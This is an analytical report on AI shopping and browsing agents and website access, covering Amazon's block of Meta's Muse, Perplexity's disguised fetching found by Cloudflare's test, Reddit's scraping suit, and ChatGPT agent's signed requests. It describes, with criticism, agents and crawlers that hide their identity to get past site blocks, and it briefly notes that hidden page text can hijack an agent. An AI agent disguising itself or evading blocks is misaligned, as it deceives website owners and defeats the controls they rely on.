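Muse contains no ads, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects the free version to be enough for the vast majority of people. The subscriptions, at $20 and $100 a month, help cover the computing costs of heavy users. Wang also told Axios that Meta is exploring ways to earn money from commerce. If that meant payments from shops, Meta could favour the shops that paid most without breaking its promise about ad systems.

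Meta says people can opt out of having their interactions used to train its AI models, so training is on by default. Axios also reports that the company can by default use the queries people send to its models. Comet and the personal ChatGPT plans have the same default. Muse's default could cover more data, since the agent may be reading the user's email and calendar as well as shop pages. But "interactions" is vague and may not include everything the agent reads.

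Meta has also promised a version called Muse Confidential VM, planned for release before the end of 2026. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies Meta can access the standard version.

The model still needs a readable copy of the page. The usual solution is a processor that keeps its memory unreadable even to the company that owns the machine. The model would need the same protection, because the user would gain much less if Meta protected the virtual machine but sent each page to an ordinary server for the model to read. If Meta protects the whole process, it could see less of a shopping trip than Perplexity sees through Comet, even though the browser runs in Meta's cloud.

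### Amazon's block

*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported the block late on Sunday, 20 September. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta had declined. That weekend, people who sent the agent to Amazon began to see a popup warning about Amazon's conditions.

According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Meta had never told it Muse would enter the store, that the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Constantin also reports Amazon's claims that Muse scrapes account data and shows people products without regard to their shopping history. Herrera (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse AI is exploding in popularity* that, according to Amazon, Meta never asked for permission.

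Meta didn't respond to questions from several news organisations about the block. The claim that Muse hides what it is therefore relies on Amazon's account, though Meta could have denied it.

Amazon objects that passwords are captured and stored. Meta agrees that it stores them, but says the agent can't read them there. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) finds that Amazon's account partly contradicts Meta's, though the two are easier to reconcile than that suggests. Amazon has no way to check how well Meta protects the passwords, which is a reasonable worry for a shop, and American Express seems to share it. In November it warned customers that agents which sign in with their credentials may no longer be able to connect, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026).

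Instead of handing over a password, customers of many email and calendar services can authorise an outside program directly, with limits on what it can do, and withdraw the permission later. Only Amazon could offer this in its own store, and doing so would mean deciding to let agents in.

Shopping was a popular use of Muse, and users lost it at the largest online shop in the country. In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and that over a quarter of those using it shopped with it, spending an average of more than $200 per purchase (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*). If that share holds for everyone who set it up, at least 2.5 million people shopped with an agent that couldn't shop at Amazon. They could still order by hand, as Comet's users could,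 but losing the agent's price comparison may cost them more on a $200 purchase than on paper towels.

In the popup, Amazon also told them, after the fact, that they were the ones breaking an agreement. Amazon has gone no further in public, but Resy, a restaurant booking service, says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

### Agents that give their names

Amazon holds Muse to the same rule as Comet. Meta could meet the demand for openness by having Muse identify itself. Amazon could still refuse Muse access, as it has often done with other software that identifies itself.

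In July 2025 Amazon changed its site's code to keep out new AI agents from Google, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Updates Code to Keep Out Google AI Shopping Tools*, which cites The Information. The next month it added six more AI crawlers to its robots.txt file, including ones from Meta and Google, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). In November it blocked more of the bots OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, according to Modern Retail (2025). A robots.txt rule identifies a program by the name it gives, so it can only turn away programs that identify themselves accurately.

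Some of these refusals had little to do with shopping. Juozas Kaziukėnas, the independent analyst who spotted the August change, thought Amazon was trying to stop AI companies from training models on its data. A shop could refuse that and still welcome a customer's agent. The changes aimed at Google's agents and ChatGPT are more relevant to Muse, because people use those products to find things to buy.

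Amazon's statements about Google's and OpenAI's agents in 2026 are less clear. TechSpot writes that Amazon is "actively working to block" them, but quotes nobody at Amazon about either company. *Les sites web tel qu'Amazon, Delta et JPMorgan Chase ferment leurs portes*, an article on a French site for programmers, puts Amazon among the businesses shutting out agents such as Dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched in late September, and Muse. Amazon's public statements mostly apply one general rule to every outside agent, but its written terms are stricter. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) quotes a ban on "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", and the ban makes no exception for robots that identify themselves.

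Amazon does allow outside AI when it sets the terms. In September 2026, the same month it blocked Muse, it announced a plugin that brings sellers' Amazon data into AI tools they already use, including Anthropic's Claude, where the plugin is in beta. Westmoreland (2026), in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*, presents this as a convenience for sellers. Amazon can evidently share account data with another company's AI when it wants to. The plugin is easier for Amazon to allow than Muse, because Amazon chooses what goes through it and sellers checking their stock aren't there to look at ads.

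Walmart and Best Buy, by contrast, accept Muse, and so does Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects the industry to split, with companies like Amazon wanting to keep the human attention they sell to advertisers. Shopify sells software and payment services to merchants, so an order placed by an agent is worth about as much to it as one placed by a person.

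### Buy for Me on other retailers' sites

Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, does to other retailers much of what Muse did to Amazon. It lets people buy products from other websites without leaving Amazon's app. Herrera reports that Amazon includes brands automatically and leaves it to them to opt out. Some small merchants complained in early 2026 that Amazon was offering their products without their agreement, but Amazon says brands are free to leave.

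This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that Meta never asked for permission, since Amazon didn't ask these brands either. But Amazon says it removes brands on request, whereas Meta refused Amazon's request to be left out. Taken literally, Amazon's rule only requires an agent to respect a business's decision, so an opt-out complies once the business has decided.

But a business can't decide whether to allow an agent it doesn't know about. Amazon noticed Muse in less than two weeks, while someone who runs a small shop alone may not find out about Buy for Me until an unusual order arrives, and then has to work out whom to contact. If Buy for Me identifies itself when it visits, the merchant at least has a chance to recognise and block it. If it doesn't, Amazon is doing what it accuses Meta of doing, to businesses much less able to defend themselves.

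Merchants may also worry about losing touch with their customers, who stay in Amazon's app throughout the purchase. Amazon's executives have the same fear about Muse. The issue could grow, because Amazon is bringing outside merchants' catalogues into its store and its Alexa assistant through its Shop Direct programme. Thompson (2026) says in *Amazon's Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping* that this raises questions about who controls the merchants' data.

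Amazon doesn't follow its own rule, which makes its position seem based more on commercial interest than on a principle about consent. But the rule can still be fair, so Amazon's conduct doesn't excuse Muse for hiding.

### The talks between Amazon and Meta

Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reports that by late November the two companies had met several times to negotiate connecting Muse to the store, and that the block was still in place. They mainly discussed advertising and how to handle search results. Herrera's unnamed sources expect any deal to need the approval of both chief executives and couldn't say whether the companies would reach one soon.

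Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, told investors in October that few customers buy through outside agents because the experience is "still not great". In November he said Amazon hadn't ruled out letting such agents in, but that they would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". Zuckerberg has sounded relaxed about retailers that hold back, and said Meta would work with them on terms that suit them.

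The main sticking points that Herrera's sources describe don't include passwords or identification. The companies are still discussing how Muse would connect to Amazon, which probably includes security, so Amazon may not have dropped those concerns. But they seem like problems that engineers at two very large companies could solve. Advertising is harder to resolve because the ads that benefit Amazon may hurt shoppers.

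A deal might require Muse to show sponsored products, or to rank products the way Amazon does. A fee from Meta would be better for the shopper, as long as Meta didn't recover the money by favouring certain products. Muse's users take no part in these talks, and a declared agent that gained access on bad terms could serve them worse than a hidden one.

### What the silence was worth to the user

The table compares Muse as Amazon describes it with the same agent if it had given its name from the start.

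| What the shopper might want | Undeclared Muse | Declared Muse |
|---|---|---|
| To use Muse on Amazon | Possible for up to twelve days | Probably refused, unless Meta made a deal |
| To use it at Walmart, Best Buy or shops on Shopify | Yes | Yes |
| To hide who they are from a shop where they log in | No | No |
| To hide their card number from the shop | Yes, with Link | Yes, with Link |
| To hide the page from Meta | No | No |
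| To know about Amazon's refusal before starting a task | No | Yes, if Meta told them |

Not identifying the agent helped the shopper only in the first row, and for less than two weeks. Muse may also have got into smaller shops that block every bot they recognise, and that benefit could last longer, though a cloud-run agent's network address often reveals that it is a bot.

But some users gave Muse their Amazon password and then received a warning about their own conduct. If Meta had asked Amazon first and been refused, it could have told people at launch that Muse didn't work there. These users still couldn't have used Muse on Amazon, but they wouldn't have handed over their passwords.

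Meta had more to gain. Its agent, Muse, could shop at Amazon from launch without Meta waiting for permission or agreeing on a price, and by the time of the block it was overtaking ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's store. It is impossible to say how much access to Amazon contributed to that, and Muse kept growing afterwards, but the first two weeks matter a great deal to a new product.

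## Perplexity's undeclared crawling and the price of publishers' pages

Amazon can bargain with Meta over Muse because it has something Meta badly wants. Most publishers of news, reviews and forum posts have less to bargain with. Their pages are often free to open, and the publishers earn money when people visit, see ads and perhaps subscribe. An AI company that answers a question from these pages uses a publisher's work but may never send the reader to the publisher's site. In May 2024, more than a year before Comet came out, the discussion forum Reddit told Perplexity to stop taking its posts.

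Reddit was complaining about Perplexity's original product, a search service that the company calls an answer engine. The user types a question, Perplexity's software finds and reads web pages, and a language model writes an answer with links. The service contacts publishers from Perplexity's computers, or those of a company Perplexity has hired, rather than through the user's browser as Comet does on Amazon.

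### What a site can ask for in robots.txt

Websites have used robots.txt files since 1994, according to *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025). In the file, a site's owner can name a bot and list the parts of the site it should stay out of, or ask every bot to stay out of the whole site. A bot that follows the convention reads the file before it opens any other page.

A robots.txt file can't stop a bot that ignores it. To block the bot, the site's owner needs a firewall that recognises it, usually by its name or network address, and refuses to send the page. The law adds little protection. In December 2025 a New York judge ruled in a case between the publisher Ziff Davis and OpenAI that crawling a site against its robots.txt doesn't break the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing technical protections. It was the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation, according to *Ziff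 Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025). A contract may give the file more legal force. Google's terms of service, for example, forbid automated access that violates its robots.txt.

Crawling, strictly speaking, means visiting pages in bulk before anyone has asked about them. A search engine does this to build its index, and an AI company may do it to collect training data. Fetching means opening a page because a user has asked a question, such as what reviewers think of a new restaurant. Perplexity has a declared name for each, PerplexityBot for crawling and Perplexity-User for fetching.

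A single fetch may cost a publisher more than a crawler's visit, because someone wanted that page's contents at that moment and might otherwise have come to read it. The fetch still looks more innocent than a crawl because it resembles a person reading one page. A publisher could sensibly allow a crawler whose search index sends it readers and block a fetcher whose answers replace visits, but only if it can tell the two apart.

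### Cloudflare's test

In the summer of 2025, some of Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity could still use their pages even though they had banned its bots in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared names. Cloudflare confirmed that the blocks were working, then bought several new domains to run its own test. No search engine had indexed the domains, and nobody could have found them by following links. Cloudflare banned all bots from them and blocked Perplexity's declared names. When it asked Perplexity what was on the sites, Perplexity answered in detail.

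Cloudflare reports that when it blocked Perplexity's declared fetcher, further requests arrived labelled as Chrome on a Mac. They came from IP addresses outside the range Perplexity publishes, and the addresses changed as Cloudflare blocked them. Across its network, Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million declared requests from Perplexity a day and attributed another 3 to 6 million undeclared daily requests to it, across tens of thousands of domains. On those figures, between 11% and 23% of Perplexity's requests were disguised.

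ChatGPT's fetcher, by contrast, stopped when the same test sites refused it access, and Cloudflare saw no further attempts under other names. So at least one large competitor ran a similar service without disguising its fetcher when a site refused it.

Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the result because it sells bot blocking and, a month earlier, had introduced a way for sites to charge crawlers. That is a reason to want Cloudflare's raw data, but the test on the new domains was simple and Perplexity could have repeated it.

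### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity responded the next day in *Agents or Bots* (2025), arguing that an assistant isn't crawling when it opens a page to answer someone's question. The company said its fetchers use the page immediately and don't store it or train on it. It also cited Google's fetchers, which override robots.txt when a user has asked for the page.

The test's design supports Perplexity on the first point. Nothing led to the new domains, so Perplexity almost certainly opened them because Cloudflare's staff had asked about them. That is fetching, which Cloudflare's phrase "stealth crawling" describes poorly. The test doesn't show whether Perplexity was secretly building an index.

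A good reason for a visit doesn't justify giving a false name. Google's fetchers at least use their own name. Perplexity had a declared name for this kind of visit, but after the test sites refused it, the next request used the name "Chrome". Perplexity compares its software to a human assistant, but an assistant turned away by a library can't fairly come back under someone else's name.

Perplexity also argued that Cloudflare had counted the wrong traffic. It said the 3 to 6 million daily requests came from Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for many customers, and that Perplexity itself made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase. Cloudflare said only that it had identified the traffic with machine learning and network signals, and according to Perplexity it declined to answer questions about its method. Outsiders have no good way to tell which number is right.

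Misattribution can't explain Perplexity's answers, though, because the contents of the blocked pages reached the company no matter whose browser collected them. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* points out that Perplexity didn't dispute this in its reply, but only described it differently. Even 45,000 requests a day would be more than 16 million a year.

*Perplexity AI Is Lying about Their User Agent* quotes a blogger's earlier complaint that Perplexity loaded pages without its advertised name and from addresses outside its published range, which left no obvious way to block it. The post suggests that Perplexity used its proper name for crawling and dropped it for fetches so that sites wouldn't refuse them. This was a guess, but Cloudflare's test fits it well.

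The crawler's false name concealed only that an AI company wanted the page, which was the reason for the block. It did nothing for the reader's privacy, because the request doesn't come from the reader's computer whichever name the crawler uses.

Browserbase's *Billions of agents, one internet* puts the operators' case more candidly than Perplexity did. It accepts that agents will have to identify themselves for the web to stay open, but expects them to do so only if they won't be "indiscriminately harmed" for it. This is a reasonable condition to set for websites, but also an admission that operators hide their agents to avoid being refused.

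ChatGPT's good record may not have lasted. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the identified page fetchers in Europe reached URLs that robots.txt disallowed, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). The figure comes from TollBit, a company that helps publishers monitor and charge bots. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* adds that ChatGPT's fetcher reached disallowed pages on roughly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt.

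That is a poor record on robots.txt, but ChatGPT didn't conceal the visits. TollBit could count them because they came under ChatGPT's own name, which a publisher who objects can block. A count of identified fetchers misses any that pass for people.

### Buying pages from an intermediary

An operator can pay another company to collect pages instead of disguising its own software. SerpApi, based in Texas, runs automated Google searches and sells the results as structured data. Google's results include short extracts from the pages they link to, so SerpApi's customers can read parts of a Reddit discussion without visiting Reddit.

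In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies that collect search results (SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy) in New York. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that the three collectors disguised their automated searches as those of ordinary people to get past SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping bots out of its results. According to Google records that Reddit subpoenaed, the three retrieved 3.1 billion results pages containing Reddit material in 13 days of July 2025. That total covers all three companies' customers and doesn't show how much went to Perplexity. SerpApi alone lists KPMG, Morgan Stanley and the United Nations among its customers.

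Reddit's better evidence comes from a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. Within hours of its publication, Perplexity was reproducing the contents. If Reddit describes the set-up correctly, Perplexity must have got the post through Google, though the test doesn't show who collected it. Reddit also says that Perplexity promised to respect robots.txt after Reddit sent it a letter in May 2024, and that Perplexity's citations of Reddit then rose forty-fold. One outside observer assumed that Reddit and Perplexity had signed a deal.

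Perplexity argued that merely buying scraped data does not violate the DMCA, and called Reddit's theory a "daisy chain", according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). Julien Khaleghy, SerpApi's chief executive, argued more appealingly in a SerpApi statement (2026) that millions of people had posted on Reddit publicly and freely, and that Reddit now wanted to make money from what they wrote.

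Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's case go ahead at the end of July 2026, as MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), explains his reasoning. The defendants had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that anyone may read. The judge compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents. He also found it plausible that Perplexity itself had bypassed SearchGuard, because Reddit alleges that Perplexity set the terms of the searches and ran them. He dismissed one of the DMCA claims against SerpApi, along with claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment.

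Days later the Ninth Circuit decided that Comet's user, not Perplexity, was probably the one visiting Amazon. The two rulings concern different laws and different machines, so they don't conflict. But they suggest that an operator has a harder time presenting the user as the visitor when the user's browser never connects to the site.

Reddit has yet to prove its allegations. The case was still going on in November 2026, when Perplexity gave up trying to use a law firm that had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

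Google has done worse with a similar suit. It sued SerpApi under the DMCA in December 2025, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case on 20 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi*, explains that the DMCA only protects barriers around copyrighted works, and the judge regarded plain search results as public facts. Google then based its claim on licensed material that appears in its results, and lost again in November. According to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, the judge wanted more detail about the licences and the works, and gave Google until 30 November to supply it. She didn't rule that SerpApi's scraping is lawful.

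Reddit got further in New York partly because it had described what its agreement with Google requires, including protection against unauthorised access. Google had said little more than that it had licences. The law on disguised fetching through an intermediary is therefore still unsettled, and may depend on how well a publisher has drafted its contracts.

SerpApi charges for its service, so if Reddit is right, Perplexity was paying SerpApi for Reddit's posts instead of paying Reddit. The judge accepted as plausible that SerpApi's tool had removed Perplexity's incentive to take a licence from Reddit, as other AI companies had done. Plenty of other vendors offer similar tools. TollBit (2026) has catalogued them and finds that many don't follow robots.txt by default.

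### What a declared visitor may have to pay

Licensing deals are the established way for AI companies to pay for content. They give a company access to a whole body of material, on certain conditions. Reddit, which has deals with Google and OpenAI, says its conditions protect its users' anonymity and privacy, which an unlicensed collector has never agreed to do.

A site can also charge by the page. TollBit's system lets a publisher send a recognised bot to a paywall instead of the article. Cloudflare introduced its version, pay per crawl, in July 2025. Cloudflare is also building an AI Index, through which sites publish their content to AI companies that subscribe, so those companies don't have to keep recrawling pages to see what has changed. Cloudflare argues that this would also save the companies money, because crawling is expensive and the results are messy.

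Publishers have quickly adopted tools to refuse AI bots or charge them. By August 2025, more than 2.5 million websites were using Cloudflare's tools to forbid AI training on their pages, though a ban on training doesn't necessarily forbid fetching a page to answer a reader's question. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that the number of bots the company redirected to its paywall rose by 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025, but this increase doesn't show how many paid.

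To see what is at stake for an operator, suppose it answers a million questions a day and opens five pages for each. That makes five million pages a day, which is within the range of undeclared traffic that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity. The prices in the table are assumptions chosen to show the scale, not any company's actual rates. The last two columns give the cost per user over a 30-day month.

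| Assumed price per page | Operator owes per day | Operator owes per year | User who asks 2 questions a day | User who asks 10 questions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | $5,000 | $1.8 million | $0.30 | $1.50 |
| 1 cent | $50,000 | $18.3 million | $3 | $15 |
| 5 cents | $250,000 | $91.3 million | $15 | $75 |

At a tenth of a cent per page, even the heavier user would cost the operator only 7.5% of Perplexity's $20 monthly subscription. The fees would use up the whole subscription at about 1.3 cents per page for the heavier user and 6.7 cents for the lighter one, before the operator paid for any computing. Someone on a free plan pays no subscription, so even a low price per page could matter there.

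The real bill would be smaller at any given price because many sites would charge nothing. It would also depend partly on whether the operator may store and reuse pages. If a thousand people ask about the same news story, an operator with a stored copy might pay once. Perplexity says it fetches pages fresh and doesn't store them, and offers this as proof of good faith, but the practice would make per-page charges as high as possible.

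At a tenth of a cent a page, Perplexity could easily afford to pay, whichever side is right about Browserbase. The undeclared traffic would cost it between $3,000 and $6,000 a day by Cloudflare's estimate and less than $45 by its own. Disguising the traffic would then mostly keep sites from refusing it. At five cents a page, Cloudflare's estimate would come to between $55 million and $110 million a year, and avoiding the fee would be a strong motive in itself.

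### Who gains when the operator doesn't pay

Perplexity's users got better answers when its disguise worked, contrary to critics who say that only the operator gains. In Cloudflare's test, when the block held, Perplexity fell back on other websites and its answers became vaguer. Perplexity gives the examples of people who research a medical condition or compare news from several sources, and a missing page could matter a good deal to them.

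But the user benefited from the page itself, which a licence would also have provided. Disguising the crawler improves the answer only if the publisher wouldn't sell a licence or the operator wouldn't buy one. Reddit has sold licences to Perplexity's competitors, so the obstacle there seems to have been the price or the conditions, though Perplexity may have thought them unreasonable.

It is harder to show that users get any of the money. Competition should push an operator to pass on some of what it saves, and Perplexity has a free version. But OpenAI, which has a licence from Reddit, also has a free plan, so an operator can offer one while paying for pages. Users of OpenAI's free plan may have to see ads in return for access. An operator still spending its investors' money can also absorb the fee for years, or keep the saving, without changing its prices. A small saving per user, as in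 the first row of the table, would probably go unnoticed in a $20 subscription.

Publishers are visibly losing human visitors, though the loss is hard to blame on Perplexity. Human visits to the sites that TollBit monitors fell by 9.4% in the second quarter of 2025, while AI bots went from one visitor in 200 at the start of the year to one in 50. About 0.12% of the visitors who reach publishers through other sites come from AI tools and about 80% come from Google, according to TollBit figures in Digiday. Readers have become less likely to click through from AI tools even to publishers that have licensing deals, so a fee may have to cover all the revenue from a lost reader.

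Much of the decline has other causes. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) cites research linking the sharp fall in visits to news sites to the AI summaries that Google shows above its own results. Perplexity also accounts for only a small part of the traffic. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that ChatGPT's fetcher is about 16 times as active as Perplexity's, counting only visits that could be identified. If Perplexity had declared every request in 2025, most publishers' income would hardly have changed.

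Publishers also pay to serve pages to bots, whether or not the bots identify themselves accurately. Meta's AI bots made 9 billion requests in the second quarter of 2026 and sent no readers back, according to an analysis by the security company DataDome reported in TechRadar's *Meta’s AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests*. When bots are disguised, publishers must also pay to detect them. Reddit says it has had to spend heavily on hardware, software and staff to keep data collectors out, and has had to ask its partners to do the same.

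Disguised bots also make pages harder for ordinary readers to reach. Cloudflare recommends that sites unwilling to block suspicious requests outright challenge them instead, so that real people can prove they are human and continue. If bots imitate Chrome on a Mac, some people using Chrome on a Mac will have to pass these checks. Publishers might eventually require everyone to log in, but that is still a prediction. The figures from 2025 and 2026 show only that pages are closing to bots.

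Payment could shut people out too. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that companies are putting up barriers on the open web so they can charge AI firms, and that these barriers lock out everyone else. Perplexity similarly warns of a two-tiered internet in which access depends on which tools the big infrastructure companies approve. The warning is self-interested but has some merit, because Google can afford a licence from Reddit more easily than a new competitor can. If only the largest operators can pay, users will have fewer of them to choose from.

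This also affects Reddit's users, who are neither Perplexity's customers nor a party to the suit. Reddit lets people delete their posts, and Engelmayer noted that this helps them speak candidly about addiction, fertility or trauma. A copy taken from Google's results can outlast the deletion. That copy may give a Perplexity user a fuller answer while harming the person who wanted the post gone.

Whether publishers post a price or negotiate private licences matters most to someone who runs an agent at home. At a tenth of a cent per page, a person who asks ten questions a day, each requiring five pages, would owe $1.50 a month, less than many people pay for a single newspaper. But Reddit isn't going to negotiate a licence with one reader. If private deals were the only option, that reader would have a good reason to disguise the agent as a Chrome browser, whereas a posted price that anyone can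 pay would let the agent in under its own name.

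## ChatGPT agent and the results of declaring

A site that posts a price for agents has to know which agent is making a request. A User-Agent string can't establish that, because any program can copy one. ChatGPT agent identifies itself with a cryptographic signature, which OpenAI began adding to the agent's requests on 25 July 2025, according to DataDome. This makes it useful to compare with Comet and Muse. Its operator is just as large and its users want the same errands done, but any site that checks the signature can tell whose agent it is.

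### How a site checks a signed request

The method comes from RFC 9421, a standard for signing web requests that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in February 2024. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, adapts the standard for bots and agents. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an IETF working group adopted the Web Bot Auth draft on 1 September 2026, long after companies had started using it.

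For ChatGPT agent, it works like this:

1. OpenAI generates two matching keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed place on chatgpt.com.
2. When the agent requests a page, OpenAI's software takes certain parts of the request, such as the site's domain, and computes a signature from them with the private key.
3. The request goes out with three extra lines. One contains the signature, another lists the parts it covers and when it expires, and the last gives chatgpt.com as the place to find the public key.
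4. The site fetches the public key, or uses a copy it has kept, and checks that the signature matches the request. Nobody can produce a matching signature without the private key.

In the request that Willison logged in August 2025, the signature covered the domain, the path of the page and the type of request, and it expired after an hour. Someone who intercepted the request could have reused it only for the same page, and for an hour at most. The request also contained a random value called a nonce, so a site that keeps a record of recent nonces can reject a reused request. Cloudflare doesn't check for repeated nonces, and instead advises operators to let signatures expire after about a minute.

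The signature proves only that the request came from someone who holds the private key matching a public key that chatgpt.com publishes. The draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) states that a signature doesn't establish whether an agent is harmless or whether the site has to let it in. If hidden text on a page hijacks ChatGPT agent, the agent's requests will still have valid signatures. The draft also warns sites not to infer anything from a missing signature, since most web requests don't have one.

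### What the signature reveals about the user

OpenAI appears to have used one key for all its users. The same key identifier appears in Willison's request, in the key that Castle, a security company, copied from OpenAI's public directory, and in code published by the ticket seller SeatGeek. A site that recognises this key can tell that OpenAI's agent is visiting, but not which customer sent it. Meunier and Major's draft forbids operators from tying a key to a specific person.

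Someone who reads the news through ChatGPT agent therefore loses no anonymity when OpenAI signs the request.

This could change. In November 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reported on Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, a scrambled code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. Without such a code, a site that wants to stop one abusive user may have to block everyone who uses the same agent. But Cloudflare's own engineers had written in *Anonymous credentials* (2025) that extending Web Bot Auth to individual users would create "an unacceptable privacy risk". The risk depends largely on whether each site receives a different code for the same person. If all sites received the same code, they could combine their records and follow a user from site to site.

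### Who signs

In late November 2026, OpenAI was still signing its requests. *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes the same three lines for OpenAI's current cloud browser. Akamai, HUMAN Security and the hosting company Vercel recognise that browser under ChatGPT agent's old entry, so many site owners can keep their existing rules.

At the end of 2025, ChatGPT agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index that signed its requests. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosure for 21 agents, but this doesn't establish that all 21 disguise themselves from websites. The count also covers disclosure to the people an agent deals with, such as the recipient of an email, and 13 of the 30 agents are business platforms, which generally leave disclosure to their customers. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but companies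 commented substantively on only four of the 30 agents, so the index may have missed some good practice. For 16 agents, the researchers found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how the agent gets its pages.

Other operators have started signing since then, or have extended it to more products:

| Operator | What it signs | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, now the cloud browser | Signs outbound requests |
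| Google | Google-Agent, for agents on Google's servers | Experimental, and only some requests |
| Amazon | Browsers that developers rent through Bedrock AgentCore | Signs with one key for the whole service |
| Meta | Muse and a web indexer | A test on a few requests since about 12 October 2026 |

Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to check network addresses as well as signatures, because not all of Google's agents sign their requests. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports DataDome's finding that Meta began signing Muse's requests in an unannounced test. The test started about three weeks after Amazon blocked Muse. The timing may be a coincidence, but the test shows that Meta could have identified Muse without redesigning it.

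All the agents in the table run in the cloud. Their operators lose less by signing requests, because requests from a data centre already look automated. A browser like Comet sends its requests from the user's home, where they are much easier to disguise as a person's. Signing is also harder for such a browser. If Perplexity put a private key in software that millions of people install, somebody would extract it and use it to impersonate Comet. Perplexity could instead keep the key on its servers, which already direct the agent, and sign each request there, but this would delay every page and require Perplexity to receive the address of each page it signed for.

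### Sites that admit signed agents and sites that refuse them

A signature helps most where a site's owner wants the agent to visit but has software that blocks bots. SeatGeek built its own check for ChatGPT agent's signatures, while Vercel verifies the agent automatically for sites on its platform. Cloudflare created a category of "signed agents" in August 2025. Its *The age of agents* sets three conditions for the category: end users generally direct the agent, the platform it runs on signs the requests, and the agent follows Cloudflare's policy.

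A website that recognises the agent may still block it. OpenAI tells site owners who use Cloudflare or Akamai to manually set its agent to "allow". It also encourages HUMAN's customers to let the verified agent reach sign-in and checkout, because shoppers most need it to work there, although those are also the pages where a bot could do a shop the most harm.

Some of the largest sites refuse AI agents. By April 2026 Amazon had blocked dozens of outside agents, including ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. In October The Verge reported that the refusals had spread well beyond shopping. According to Neely's (2026) summary of the report, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customers' accounts, Delta stops them from booking tickets, and users have met new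 blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak. Yelp admits only agents with a paid licence to its data.

The banks' reason is security, which is a strong one because a hijacked agent in a bank account could move money. Yelp's rule seems more like a way to charge for access. A signature makes such a rule easier to apply, because Yelp can tell a paying operator's agent from an impostor.

Other refusals happen by accident, when anti-bot systems mistake agents for scrapers, as Parvez (2026) explains in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. Agents from OpenAI and Meta have run into human-verification checks even on partner sites such as Walmart, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch article. Signatures could prevent many of these accidents, but only if the site's security software checks them. Browserbase, which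 works with Cloudflare on signing, compares a signed identity to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many places accept it.

These reports name sites but don't count refusals, so they can't show how often a signed agent fails or whether it fails more often than a disguised one. To find out, someone would have to send the same agent to the same sites with and without its signature.

Users lose out when a website refuses an agent that identifies itself. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT agent to watch a Delta fare overnight and book it if it falls below $200. The fare drops, but Delta turns the agent away, and by morning the price has gone up again. The user is paying for the agent but has missed the fare because it identified itself. In response to the blocks on Muse, Meta argued that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer using it.

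OpenAI also loses, because an agent that can't book flights is harder to sell. It has accepted that loss so that websites can recognise its agent, but its users lose out too, and they didn't choose to. If OpenAI let them choose, many would probably switch the signature off as soon as a site refused the agent.

### Proving good conduct without giving a name

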